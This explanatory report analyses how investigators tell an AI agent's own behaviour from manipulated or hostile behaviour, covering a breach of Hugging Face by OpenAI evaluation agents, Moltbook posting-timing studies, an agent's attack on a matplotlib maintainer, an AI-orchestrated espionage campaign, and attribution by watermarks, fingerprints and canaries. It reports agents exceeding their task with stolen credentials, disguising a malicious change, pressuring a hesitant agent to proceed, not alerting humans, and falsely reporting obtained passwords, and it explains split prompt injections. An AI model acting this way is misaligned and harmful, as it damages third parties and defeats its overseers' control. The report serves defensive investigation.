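From Hugging Face's side, the behaviour looked adversarial. The agents used stolen credentials, copied private code and disguised what they were doing. One submitted a malicious change to a private repository and described it as temporary diagnostics. But OpenAI had not deployed the agents to attack anyone. Their instructions were to use one specified weakness in one target program. In The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, says he strongly believes that OpenAI had "no malicious intent".

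The intrusion is best classed as organic, because it grew out of the task OpenAI had set and nobody directed it. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without using the intended weaknesses, but they expected the scorer to reject flags obtained this way. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have passed by submitting the ones they had calculated, and the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing.

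Wijk and colleagues studied 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. They found that about 60% mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, and about 30% mainly wanted test solutions or records of other agents' attempts. These percentages are rough, because a model sorted the agents and the researchers did not check its work closely. OpenAI (2026) had first said, in its statement of 21 July, that the models broke in to obtain test solutions, which was at best incomplete. Copying private test data would fit either motive, and only the agents' recorded reasoning could help distinguish them.

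For some individual agents, "manipulated" might be a better description. OpenAI describes one that hesitated because its task did not cover Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. The message would have been a prompt injection if a stranger had posted it, but it came from another of OpenAI's own agents, through a channel OpenAI had not meant to provide.

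More than 90% of the 533 agents that were on the board before and during the main attack took part in it, and many of them recorded that the attack was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none of those agents did. Operators should not count on agents to report one another.

### What press reports got wrong

Early reports understated how many agents and models were involved. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) blamed a single model in its headline, although OpenAI's statement that day named GPT-5.6 Sol and a second, unreleased model. Hugging Face's published account had been the fuller one for weeks. On 29 July, Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report with OpenAI's brief update.

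After the August reports, the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) corrected the number of attackers from one or two to about 700, but it says they attacked over six days. Wijk and colleagues date the main attack to 11–13 July. Six days is closer to the period of message-board activity they studied, in which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

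Other differences are small. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the outside review covered 7–13 July. The review's official period began on 26 June, though nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. Willison's timeline, based on a talk by OpenAI, lists the company's first contact with Hugging Face under 16 July, a day earlier than the technical report does. These discrepancies don't change who was responsible, but an investigator who relied on the July headlines might have stopped after finding one agent.

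### The remedies

Hugging Face fixed the flaws the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, and the company says serious alerts now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

On 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. It blocked ExploitGym, moved research workloads into microVMs and later removed Artifactory from that environment. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the internal model. High-risk workloads now have two separate layers of network controls, so a failure in one should not open a route to the internet. OpenAI's published plan emphasises isolation and monitoring much more than giving each agent its own credential.

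OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which it had not applied to these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have paged security staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because agents had regained internet access more than three days before they extracted Hugging Face's secrets. But OpenAI made the estimate afterwards, when it had already made its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, and the outside reviewers did not assess the estimate.

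Paging staff would have helped only if someone had then stopped the run. On 27 June, staff had an alert and a largely correct explanation, but the run continued. Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June alert was genuine, so if OpenAI had classed it among the most severe, this rule would have required a pause two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

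## Telling an agent's own behaviour from manipulated and hostile behaviour

OpenAI had transcripts of what its agents did in July. Someone studying a stranger's agent usually has only the text, account names and times of its public posts. These can still be useful evidence, but only where competing explanations predict different posting behaviour. If an agent would post every four hours whether it acts on its own or a hidden script controls it, regular posting can't help an investigator choose between the two.

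### The timing of posts on Moltbook

*The Moltbook Illusion* is the most ambitious attempt to identify which agents people were steering from public data alone. Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents from Moltbook's first fourteen days, and estimated human involvement from the timing of posts.

The method relies on the heartbeat, a feature of OpenClaw, the framework Moltbook was designed for. The heartbeat wakes an agent on a schedule, and the agent then decides whether there is anything to do. Moltbook's early instructions told agents to leave at least four hours between visits. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals, while an agent told to post by a person would do so at irregular times.

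Li measured this with the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between an agent's posts, which is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. The following example uses two invented agents with five posts each.

| Gaps between posts, in hours | Mean | Standard deviation | CoV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.2, 9, 1, 26 | 9.05 | 10.4 | 1.15 |

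Li counted a CoV below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous operation and a CoV above 1.0 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 authors with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, 54.8% scored above 1.0, and the rest fell in between. Authors with fewer posts, who made up 82% of the total, got no score.

The 54.8% is a share of accounts, not of activity, and it leaves out most accounts. In The Shamblog, Scott Shambaugh misreads it, citing the study as estimating that 54% of Moltbook activity came from humans masquerading as bots. The high-scoring accounts make up just under 10% of all the agents in the data. Even if Li's interpretation is right, many of them could be real agents whose owners sometimes told them to post.

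### How an unprompted agent would score

A simple calculation, which is not in Li's paper, shows how an agent could get a middling score without any human prompting. Suppose an agent wakes at perfectly regular intervals and posts each time with probability p, independently of what it did before. The number of wake-ups from one post to the next then follows a geometric distribution, with mean 1/p and standard deviation √(1 − p)/p. Dividing the second by the first gives:

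CoV = √(1 − p)

The length of the interval cancels out, so the result is the same for a four-hour schedule and a 30-minute one.

| Chance of posting at each wake-up | CoV | Li's category |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.32 | Autonomous |
| 50% | 0.71 | Ambiguous |
| 25% | 0.87 | Ambiguous |
| 10% | 0.95 | Ambiguous |

The agent falls below 0.5 only if it posts at more than 75% of its wake-ups. An agent that usually reads the site and finds nothing to add would fall outside Li's autonomous category, although nobody had prompted it. The 15.3% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of agents that ran unprompted.

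This model never gives a long-run score above 1.0, so it can't by itself explain the 54.8%. But ordinary events can raise a regular agent's score above that. Moltbook went offline for about two days during the study. An agent with 20 gaps of four hours and one of 44 hours has a CoV of about 1.44. Li describes removing gaps shorter than one second but does not mention removing the gap left by the outage.

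The schedule also changed in the middle of Li's study. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) compared archived copies of Moltbook's instructions and found that the interval between visits dropped from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. An agent that posted at every visit for five days on the old schedule and five days on the new one would have a CoV of about 1.24, so Li would have classed it as human-influenced even though it had only followed its instructions.

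Agents can also act between heartbeats. According to United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine*, OpenClaw responds to incoming messages, signals from other services and timed jobs as well as to its regular checklist. Li left comments out of the calculation to avoid this problem, since agents often comment in response to something, but a message or a timed job can also lead to a post.

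The opposite mistake is just as easy. Someone could write ten posts by hand and have a script publish one every four hours, and the account would score close to zero. Li acknowledges that operators could imitate a heartbeat this way but considers it inconvenient, even though scheduling posts is a standard feature of social media software. Li's figures also give some reason for doubt. The typical agent in the autonomous group made 11.3 posts a day, while an agent posting once every four hours could make only six. Some of these agents may have been following the new 30-minute schedule, but others may have been scripts unrelated to Moltbook's heartbeat.

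Zerhoudi and colleagues provide the best evidence that irregular timing doesn't mean a person is posting. They examined 100 of the most active agents still running near the end of a 40-day period and found that 99 had irregular timing, but most of these accounts acted far too fast for a person. One made 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. The accounts worked in rapid bursts separated by long pauses, which is enough to produce a high CoV. The test differed from Li's because it counted comments as well as posts and set the threshold for irregularity at 0.7. The result also shows only that software was posting, and a person might still have told it what to post.

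Time of day has similar limits as evidence. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites researchers who found that activity on Moltbook peaked during North American and European business hours, and who took this as a sign that people were often triggering the posts. That may be right, but an agent on a laptop also stops when its owner closes the lid at night. Shambaugh tried a time-of-day analysis of the agent that had attacked him. Much of its activity was in reply to other people, so he warns on The Shamblog that the pattern probably reflected when American users were awake.

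### Checking the method without known cases

Li had no labelled cases of agents running unprompted and agents steered by hand, and looked for indirect support for the method. A direct test would run agents of both kinds and check whether the scores differ between them.

In the first version of the paper, dated 7 February, Li seemed to find that the timing of agents' posts was related to their content and to the agents' owners. Li reported that 28.5% of the most irregular agents had owners with no followers on X, compared with 18.3% of the most regular. Posts by irregular agents also had about twice the average score for signs of human influence, such as promotional language. Li argued that if timing reflected only random variation, "we would expect no systematic relationship with content or owner profiles".

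Five days later, the second version found no significant relationship with either. Li now argued that timing, content and ownership measure different aspects of human involvement. This is possible, since an owner can have an agent advertise something on a regular schedule. The second version also measured content more crudely, by matching keywords and phrases. But by the first version's reasoning, random variation would also produce no relationship.

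The main results also changed a great deal between versions. The share of autonomous authors fell from 26.5% to 15.3%, and the share of human-influenced authors rose from 36.8% to 54.8%. For the later version, Li added four days of data, raised the minimum from three posts to five, and excluded the timing of comments. Each change is defensible, but a measure this sensitive to them can't support precise claims about how many agents people were steering.

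That leaves the outage as the main evidence for the method. Li reports that 87.7% of the authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and concludes that human-operated agents returned first. This test has several problems.

- Moltbook's token reset forced every owner to reconnect their agent, including owners who never told it what to post. An early return shows that an owner was paying attention, which is different from steering the agent's posts.
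- The 36.9% comes from the first version of the paper. In the second version, 54.8% of all classified authors were irregular, so the difference is smaller than it appears.
- The same paper also gives the opposite account. It says that 47.9% of active authors looked autonomous in the days after the restart, up from 9.2% before the outage, because heartbeat-driven agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before people did.

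The gap left by the outage might explain both results. Any agent that posted before the outage and again soon after it would have one very long gap between posts, and therefore a high CoV, however regular its posting was otherwise. The 47.9% figure comes from a three-day window that began after the restart, so it excludes that gap, and the returning agents look much more regular. If this explanation is right, the result of the outage test came from the outage itself.

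The dates are also uncertain. Li's methods section dates the outage from 17:35 UTC on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is 67 hours and 50 minutes, but Li calls it a 44-hour outage throughout the paper. The introduction gives 1 February as the day the site went offline. An outage starting at 17:35 that day would have lasted 43 hours and 50 minutes, so the methods section probably has the wrong start date. But then the site would have been offline for all of 2 February, when Li counts 101 comments from four busy accounts. Zerhoudi and colleagues also describe a spike in activity around 1 and 2 February. Anyone reusing the test should first establish when the site was down.

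### Who started the viral stories

Li used the timing scores to argue that people were behind Moltbook's most famous content. For each of six themes, including consciousness, the religion of Crustafarianism and hostility to humans, Li found the first post containing certain keywords and looked up its author's score. None of these authors was clearly autonomous.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Li could classify only four of the six authors by timing, and only 15.3% of all classified authors counted as autonomous. Four classified authors picked at random would therefore include no autonomous ones about 51% of the time (0.847⁴).

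Li also noted that the themes became less common after the outage, and took this as a sign that they had depended on human effort. Hostile posts about humans fell the most, from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%. But the phrase "my human", which Li attributes to Moltbook's own instructions, also fell, from 17.2% to 4.4%, a larger proportional drop than for consciousness or Crustafarianism. If content that the platform had suggested could fall this much, a fall in the other themes is not good evidence that people had been writing them.

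Some of Li's other reasons are based on the text of the posts. The first consciousness post discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, which Li considers consistent with careful human composition. Language models write this kind of text easily, so it is weak evidence of who had the idea. The deliberate absurdity of Crustafarianism's founding post, which offered 63 seats for prophets, is weak evidence for the same reason.

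People had the means and motive to stage the famous posts, and may well have done so. But Li's conclusion that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven" goes well beyond the timing evidence.

### Finding accounts that work together

Timing is more useful for comparing accounts. Li found that four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, together wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4% of those collected in the first part of the study. Of their comments with readable times, 99.8% were posted on 5 February. Two or more of the accounts commented on each of 877 posts, with a median gap of 12 seconds between their comments.

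The 32.4% is a share of the comments Li collected. Moltbook counted about 3.86 million comments over the full fourteen days, and the four accounts' known comments are 3.4% of that total. The accounts may have written others that Li did not collect, so their true share could be higher.

The volume leaves little doubt that software was posting, but it is harder to say whether the four accounts had the same operator. Li first concludes from the timing that one person controlled all four, arguing that independent agents could not have matched their timing by chance. But independent agents can have similar timing if they react to the same thing. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that half of all first comments on Moltbook arrived within 55 seconds of the post, and Brach and colleagues found a median of 34 seconds in the first twelve days. Two unrelated scripts that both watch the list of new posts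 will often comment within seconds of each other.

A better test would compare the 12-second gap with the gaps between other fast commenters on the same posts. If unrelated pairs of accounts also had a median gap of about 12 seconds, the gap would be no evidence of a common operator, but if their median was ten minutes, it would be fairly strong evidence.

The text of the comments does not settle the question either. Li measured how similar each account's comments were to one another, with higher scores meaning more alike. The four accounts averaged 0.157, compared with 0.258 for a sample of other accounts, so their comments were unusually varied. Comments from different accounts in the group were about as similar (0.160) as comments from the same account. Li acknowledges that this could mean several operators or one operator using many different prompts. The sudden start and stop of all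 four on 5 February still makes some connection likely. But Moltbook shortened its schedule that day, so an investigator should check how other busy accounts behaved before treating the shared date as evidence of a link.

Other researchers have looked for coordination in who replies to whom. *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset built for detecting coordinated agents, records how often one agent's comment was followed by another agent's comment on the same post. In a community called crab-rave, this happened after 97.32% of the comments by each of three accounts. That suggests the three were active on the same posts, but it does not show that their comments triggered the replies, because almost any comment on a busy post will have another one after it. To show influence, researchers would need to compare these posts with similar ones where the three accounts had not commented.

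Ownership records can also mislead. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99.99% of the X accounts linked to agents were linked to only one agent, and concluded that Moltbook had "no bot farms". But Moltbook's limit of one agent per X account would produce this figure even if some people had opened many X accounts. In the same study, 71.1% of the X accounts had a default picture and no biography. These accounts could be disposable or just little used, as could the accounts without followers that Li counted.

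In *MoltGraph*, the X account of Moltbook's founder was linked to 2,328 agents, and no other X account was linked to more than four. The dataset's creators believe he made these agents to maintain and test the site. This is a reasonable guess, and it suggests that even thousands of accounts with one owner may not be a hostile operation. Li similarly argues that, for steering in general, timing can't distinguish a manipulator from an owner who is testing an agent or making art with it.

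### When planted text steers an agent

Li's two main categories, autonomous and human-influenced, don't cover an agent that a stranger has steered by prompt injection. Li cites a report by the Simula Research Laboratory, a Norwegian research institute, that found prompt injections in 2.6% of the Moltbook content it examined. If they were spread evenly, an agent that read 20 posts would have about a 41% chance of meeting at least one, but this doesn't show how many agents obeyed. Injection attempts are also hard to count, because many ordinary posts tell readers to do something. Another study, cited by Zerhoudi and colleagues, found language calling for action in about 18% of 39,026 posts.

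A hijacked agent can still post on its normal schedule. Suppose an agent that runs every four hours starts at noon, reads a post with a hidden instruction to promote a cryptocurrency, and publishes an advertisement at 12:01. The gap since its last post is the usual four hours, so its CoV stays close to zero and Li's method would class it as autonomous.

The effect may also be delayed. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* quotes researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, who warn that an attacker can split an instruction into pieces that each look harmless. The agent saves the pieces in its memory and combines them days later. An investigator who checked only what the agent had read just before the advertisement would find nothing suspicious.

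The best way for an outside observer to look for planted text is to compare agents that encountered it with agents that did not. Suppose 30 of the 200 agents that commented under a post later advertised the same cryptocurrency, compared with 2 of 2,000 similar agents that had not commented there. The post would be a likely cause, especially if the 30 agents had different owners. If they shared an owner, a simpler explanation would be that the owner had told them all to do it. This method misses agents that read the post without commenting, since reading leaves no public trace. The platform could include these agents, because its server can record which posts it sent to which account.

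Moltbook's own instructions, which agents fetched and followed on a schedule, need the same scrutiny. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared activity before and after six changes to those instructions. When Moltbook limited what agents could do on their first day, the average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. When it told agents not to promote cryptocurrency in its main community, such posts there fell by 83%.

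The second result partly reflects a general fall in posting. Cryptocurrency's share of posts in that community dropped only from 40.5% to 35.7%. Still, if many unrelated agents change their behaviour on the same day, an investigator should check for a new version of the instructions before looking for a conspiracy.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

The February 2026 attack on Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer, is a good test of how much this kind of evidence can show, because many people examined the agent's activity closely and its operator eventually came forward. Willison (2026) recounted at the time that Shambaugh had rejected code from the agent, MJ Rathbun, which offered a small performance improvement for an issue labelled as suitable for beginners.

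The Shamblog lists the evidence for each of Shambaugh's three explanations: an agent acting alone, an operator directing it, and a person posing as an AI.

| Evidence | What it supports | Why it does not settle the case |
|---|---|---|
| 59 hours of activity, day and night | Software did the posting | One short message from the operator would leave the same pattern |
| Posts of about 1,000 words in quick succession, with invented facts | An AI did the research and writing | The operator could have asked for them |
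| Spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes in the operator's statement, but straight apostrophes in the agent's posts | The operator and the agent wrote their own texts | It does not show whose idea the attack was |
| An apology, and no further attacks | The operator was not trolling | The operator could have ordered the apology too |
| Six days of silence, then an anonymous statement | The operator had something to hide | Fear of public anger would have the same effect |
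| A RATHBUN cryptocurrency | Someone could profit from the attention | It appeared only after the story had begun to spread, so a stranger could have created it |

The first two rows make it very unlikely that a person wrote the post by hand. One of Shambaugh's reasons for not ruling this out was that nothing like the attack had happened before. That reason is weaker now that 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* has described another agent that wrote several angry blog posts after Wikipedia's editors banned it. Two cases don't show that either agent acted unprompted, but they make it more plausible that an agent would respond to rejection this way.

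It is much harder to tell whether an agent acted alone or its operator directed it, because most of the evidence on this point comes from the operator, who had good reason to play down their own role.

The operator's account is at least detailed and plausible. They say they told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, set its own reminders and blog often, so that they could follow its work without getting messages. When it reported a comment on its code, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack, they say, they told it only to "act more professional". If this is true, the attack was the agent's own behaviour, though the operator would still bear much of the blame for telling it not to ask.

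The agent's personality file, SOUL.md, fits this account. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to push back against intimidation, but also not to be "an asshole". The operator and the agent each published a copy, and the two match except that the agent's lacks the last few lines. Shambaugh counts this as evidence that the agent acted alone. But the operator controlled the agent and could post to its blog, so the copies are not independent.

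The agent's own statements are even weaker evidence. In a GitHub comment, it said that only after the attack had its operator told it to stop arguing with maintainers, which supports the operator's story. But the same comment implied that the agent had deployed itself, and The Shamblog advises readers not to rely too much on it. By then, according to a reader's comment on the blog, people had filled the agent's GitHub pages with attempted prompt injections. Anything the agent wrote after the story spread might therefore reflect what strangers had told it.

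The probabilities Shambaugh assigns to his three explanations add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a stranger having steered the agent before the attack. Nobody has produced evidence that this happened, but it was possible. OpenClaw's standard SOUL.md invites the agent to update the file as it learns who it is, and Shambaugh had suggested before the operator came forward that an agent could edit itself into a more combative character. The operator later said that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on, and that they did not know when the line "Don't stand down" had entered the file. The attack was partly manipulated if the agent added the line after reading a post designed to make agents more defiant, but still organic if the agent picked it up from ordinary posts or the operator wrote it.

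The agent still most likely acted alone, as Shambaugh believes. His estimate of 75% is reasonable, though a few of those percentage points should go to the possibility that planted text caused the behaviour. A dated history of SOUL.md would show when each line appeared. Without that history and the operator's private messages to the agent, further study of the agent's public activity is unlikely to change the odds much.

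### What each signal can separate

The table assumes that an investigator has only public traces, except where it says otherwise.

| Signal | What it can help to separate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced posts | Scheduled software from a person posting by hand | Whether the agent was unprompted, running a person's script or hijacked |
| Unevenly spaced posts | Very little without other evidence | Whether the cause was a person, a selective agent, an outage or a new schedule |
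| Activity day and night, or many actions a second | Software from a single person posting by hand | Whether anyone told the software what to do |
| Several accounts acting within seconds of each other, far more often than unrelated fast accounts do | Linked accounts from independent ones | Whether they have one operator or several who use the same tool |
| Many unrelated agents changing on the same day | A change by the platform from separate decisions by owners | Whether someone planted a widely read post that day |
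| The same unusual act by agents that met a certain post, but not by similar agents that did not | Planted text from behaviour that arose separately in each agent | Who planted the text, and whether they meant harm |
| An act that fits the agent's standing instructions, in a copy dated before the event | Organic behaviour from a steered act, though only as a matter of likelihood | Whether the operator also sent a private message |
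| Repeated acts that benefit the operator and continue after complaints | Adversarial behaviour from an accident | Whether a thief is using the operator's account |
| The full text the model received, with the source of each part (a private record) | Organic behaviour from an act that someone prompted | Why the operator deployed the agent |

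## Tracing an agent's action to the operator responsible

An agent's public traces may suggest whether it acted on its own, but someone who wants it stopped has to find its operator. Suppose an agent on a booking marketplace keeps threatening a hotel manager and demanding refunds for stays that never happened. How quickly anyone can find its operator depends on the evidence they have.

### What an investigator might hold

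| Evidence | What it identifies | Time needed | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signed request | The operator's key, and usually a domain name | Minutes | A stolen or lent key, or a domain registered under a false name |
| Platform and payment records | An account, with an email address, card or company behind it | Hours for the platform, often weeks for an outsider who needs a court order | False identities and stolen cards |
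| Network evidence | The server or connection that the agent used | Days to months | Rented servers and relays that hide the real address |
| The vendor's own abuse detection | The account that paid for the model, and what it sent to the model | Ten days in one large case, counted from detection | Other vendors' models, and events outside the vendor's systems |
| Only the agent's behaviour | The model or, if the vendor helps, the account | Minutes for the model, perhaps hours for the account | Models that operators run themselves, and false matches |

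The times are rough estimates, apart from the ten days.

If the threats came in signed requests, the marketplace could look up the domain and write to its owner the same day. But only operators who have chosen to identify themselves sign their requests, so the marketplace will find many careless operators this way but few hostile ones.

The marketplace can also check who registered the account and whose card paid for it, but even verified details can mislead. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal group that sent people to fake identity-check sites, which passed their details to the real ones. The victims completed a genuine check, and the group took over the verified session. A platform that traced such an account would find a person whose documents were real but who knew nothing about the account.

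Investigators can trace a network address to a hosting company or internet provider, which may name its customer if a court orders it to. Experienced attackers use servers they can abandon, so investigators often depend on the attackers' mistakes. Anthropic found that one criminal had exposed the address of his working server. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) reports that in another campaign, the security company Palo Alto Networks identified the attacker's model and agent software from session logs the attacker had left exposed. In the Hugging Face case, investigators had to combine several such traces before they could link the intrusion to OpenAI.

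### An espionage campaign seen by the vendor

A vendor can instead start with the account and identify the victims from there. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the group as Chinese and state-sponsored. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

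The vendor's records showed how the work was divided between the AI and people, which no victim could have seen. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, partly because several requests arrived per second, too fast for a person to send. People chose the targets and approved a few important steps, such as moving from scanning a system to attacking it.

Those records also contained false information. The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. Their software split the attack into small tasks, each of which looked legitimate alone. According to Anthropic, this hid the group long enough for it to launch the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. An investigator who read only one session might have concluded that the account belonged to an honest security tester.

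Claude's own reports were unreliable too. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords, which then did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery. An investigator should therefore check any break-in an agent reports against the victim's logs.

Anthropic could see only how the group used Claude, not any other models it may have used. Its report does not explain how it concluded that the Chinese state was behind the accounts. Security companies often withhold such evidence to protect their methods, but readers have to take the conclusion on trust. In *Threat Intelligence*, a description of its work, Anthropic commits to working out who is responsible only "where the evidence allows".

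Sometimes the evidence is strong enough to identify individuals. In its 2026 report, Anthropic identified two members of another hacking group as undergraduates at a university in the Chinese province of Hunan. But Anthropic warns that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it. Individuals using AI now run campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier.

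This route depends on the vendor noticing the activity. A campaign that sends thousands of requests against 30 organisations has a fair chance of being noticed, but an agent that sends one hotel manager a few threats a day probably doesn't.

### Why watermarks and fingerprints stop at the model

If the vendor has noticed nothing and the marketplace's records don't identify the operator, the manager has only the agent's messages and behaviour as evidence. Two techniques can extract information from these, but both identify a model rather than the agent's operator.

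A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that the vendor adds to a model's text. Chocron and colleagues describe the most common kind. Before the model picks each token (a word or part of a word), software divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and makes green tokens slightly more likely. If the lists are the same size, a 200-token text without a watermark should contain about 100 green tokens. A count of 130 would occur by chance less than once in 50,000 texts, so it is strong evidence that the watermarked model wrote the text.

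But the model adds the same pattern for every customer. A vendor could give each account its own pattern and test the threatening message against all of them, but with a million accounts, about a dozen innocent ones would reach 130 green tokens by chance. Many threats are also much shorter than 200 tokens, which makes the test weaker. Rewriting the text with a second model can also remove the pattern.

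Fingerprinting identifies a model by its characteristic behaviour, so it needs no help from the vendor. In November 2026, Pasquini and colleagues reported one of the best results so far. They put passwords and keys in decoy computer services to attract attacking agents. To get these credentials, an agent had to name its model and write several short documents, such as a risk assessment. The researchers then compared how often short sequences of letters appeared in these documents and in samples from known models.

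The researchers ran attacks with 15 models. On the two decoys that collected both names and documents, the method identified the right model in 90 to 92% of runs, and in 88 to 90% when it used the names alone. Agents often gave a false name first, usually that of a retired model. One agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 gave the names of six older models before its own. The researchers therefore excluded names on a list of commonly borrowed ones and took the first plausible name that remained.

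An operator can easily make declared names unreliable by telling the agent to lie. When the researchers tried this with six of the models, the accuracy of the declared names fell from 95% to 8%, while the accuracy of identification by writing style fell only from 81% to 77%. The 77% is probably optimistic, because the researchers already had samples from the same models doing the same task. Across all 15 models, writing style alone identified the model correctly in only 36 to 54% of runs, depending on the decoy and on how much the test resembled the samples.

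Pasquini and colleagues could also identify the software around the model. One decoy left a request unanswered for 150 seconds and recorded when the agent's software timed out. Using this and a few similar tests, they distinguished four programs, including OpenClaw and Claude Code, in 92% of runs.

Other fingerprints depend heavily on that software. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, identified models from the clicks, scrolling and pauses of agents browsing the web. When they changed the software that controlled the browser, a classifier trained with the old software did little better than chance. *CAPTA* (2026) instead compares an agent's answers to prepared multiple-choice questions with those of candidate models. This works only if the agent answers the questions, and an agent that only sends threats might not.

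Suppose one of these methods correctly shows that the threats come from GPT-5.6 Luna running in OpenClaw. Thousands of other customers' agents could be running the same model in OpenClaw, but the manager now knows which vendor to ask. To find the account, the vendor needs something it can look up in its own logs.

### The canary protocol, step by step

Chocron and colleagues propose sending that signal through the agent itself. The investigator puts something distinctive, called a canary, where the agent will read it. The agent's software passes the text to the model, so the canary ends up in the vendor's logs, next to the account that paid for the call. In the hotel manager's case, it would work like this:

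1. **Place the canary.** The marketplace's abuse team replies to the agent from the manager's account and includes an invented complaint number, LX-7Q40-PK.
2. **Note the time.** The marketplace records that the agent's account collected the message at 15:20:10.
3. **Ask the vendor.** The team sends the vendor the number and a short window, such as 15:18 to 15:22, to allow for delays and inaccurate clocks. If it doesn't know which vendor to ask, it can ask every vendor that takes part.
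4. **Search the logs.** The vendor looks for the number in everything its models received during the window. The marketplace does not see anyone else's sessions.
5. **Return the matches.** The vendor ranks the matching sessions and their accounts. It can then warn or suspend an operator itself, or pass the details on for investigation.

The operator doesn't have to cooperate or register in advance. The search takes little work because the vendor checks only the sessions active in those four minutes.

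The marketplace can do this because the agent accepts replies. If an agent only makes contact on its own initiative, the investigator has to predict where it will go next. For example, if it is working through Lisbon's hotels in alphabetical order, the investigator could place canaries in the inboxes of the next few. If the prediction is wrong, the agent never reads a canary and the search finds nothing, but it does not implicate anyone else.

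A canary code on a public web page is riskier, because every agent that reads the page will carry the code into its vendor's logs. The website should show each visitor a different code and record which one the suspect received. The operator might also notice the code and send it to somebody else's agent, so a match should prompt an inquiry but not be treated as proof.

### Exact strings and signals carried by meaning

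A complaint number is a lexical canary, meaning the vendor finds it by searching for an exact string. A random code of this length is very unlikely to appear in an unrelated session. In their hacking exercises, Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they put into a conversation or a server's response, when operators did not filter what their agents read.

Ordinary software can accidentally alter or drop a code that must be preserved exactly. A phone agent may mishear the code, and a browsing agent may leave it out when summarising the page. In the hacking exercises, codes in file names and visible text reached the model more often than codes in hidden fields.

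A hostile operator can also rewrite everything before the model sees it. The vendor can instead use a semantic canary, which it recognises by meaning or style. For example, the manager's replies might sound anxious, keep returning to one subject or phrase every request as a question. These features can survive rewording, and the vendor detects them with a classifier, a small model trained to recognise each one.

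Many people write anxious messages, so the protocol uses a combination of features rather than a single one. The investigator draws k features at random from a long list, keeps the choice secret and works all of them into the text. The vendor counts a session as a match if it finds at least m of the k. In the conversation tests, the list had 30 features, which allows 142,506 different sets of five. An operator who knew the whole list would still not know which five to look for.

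An invented example, which is not from the paper, shows how the choice of m affects the results. Suppose each feature occurs naturally in 20% of sessions, and the classifier finds a planted feature 90% of the time. If all the features are independent, five signals give these results:

| Signals required | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions that match anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 5.8% |
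| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 0.03% |

Requiring every signal would protect innocent customers best, but it would miss two guilty sessions in five.

### Tests in three settings

Chocron and colleagues tested semantic canaries on conversations, web pages and hacking exercises, each time planting five signals.

| Setting | Test material | Signals required | True matches | False matches |
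|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Synthetic 12-turn chats, with about 180,000 unmarked ones for comparison | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web | Real web pages, with about 200,000 unmarked ones | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Cyber | An agent attempting 15 hacking challenges, with 150 unmarked sessions | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

The rates of true matches are similar, but the rates of false matches differ greatly. On the web, requiring all five signals would reduce false matches from 10.6% to 2.0%, but true matches would fall to 86.3%.

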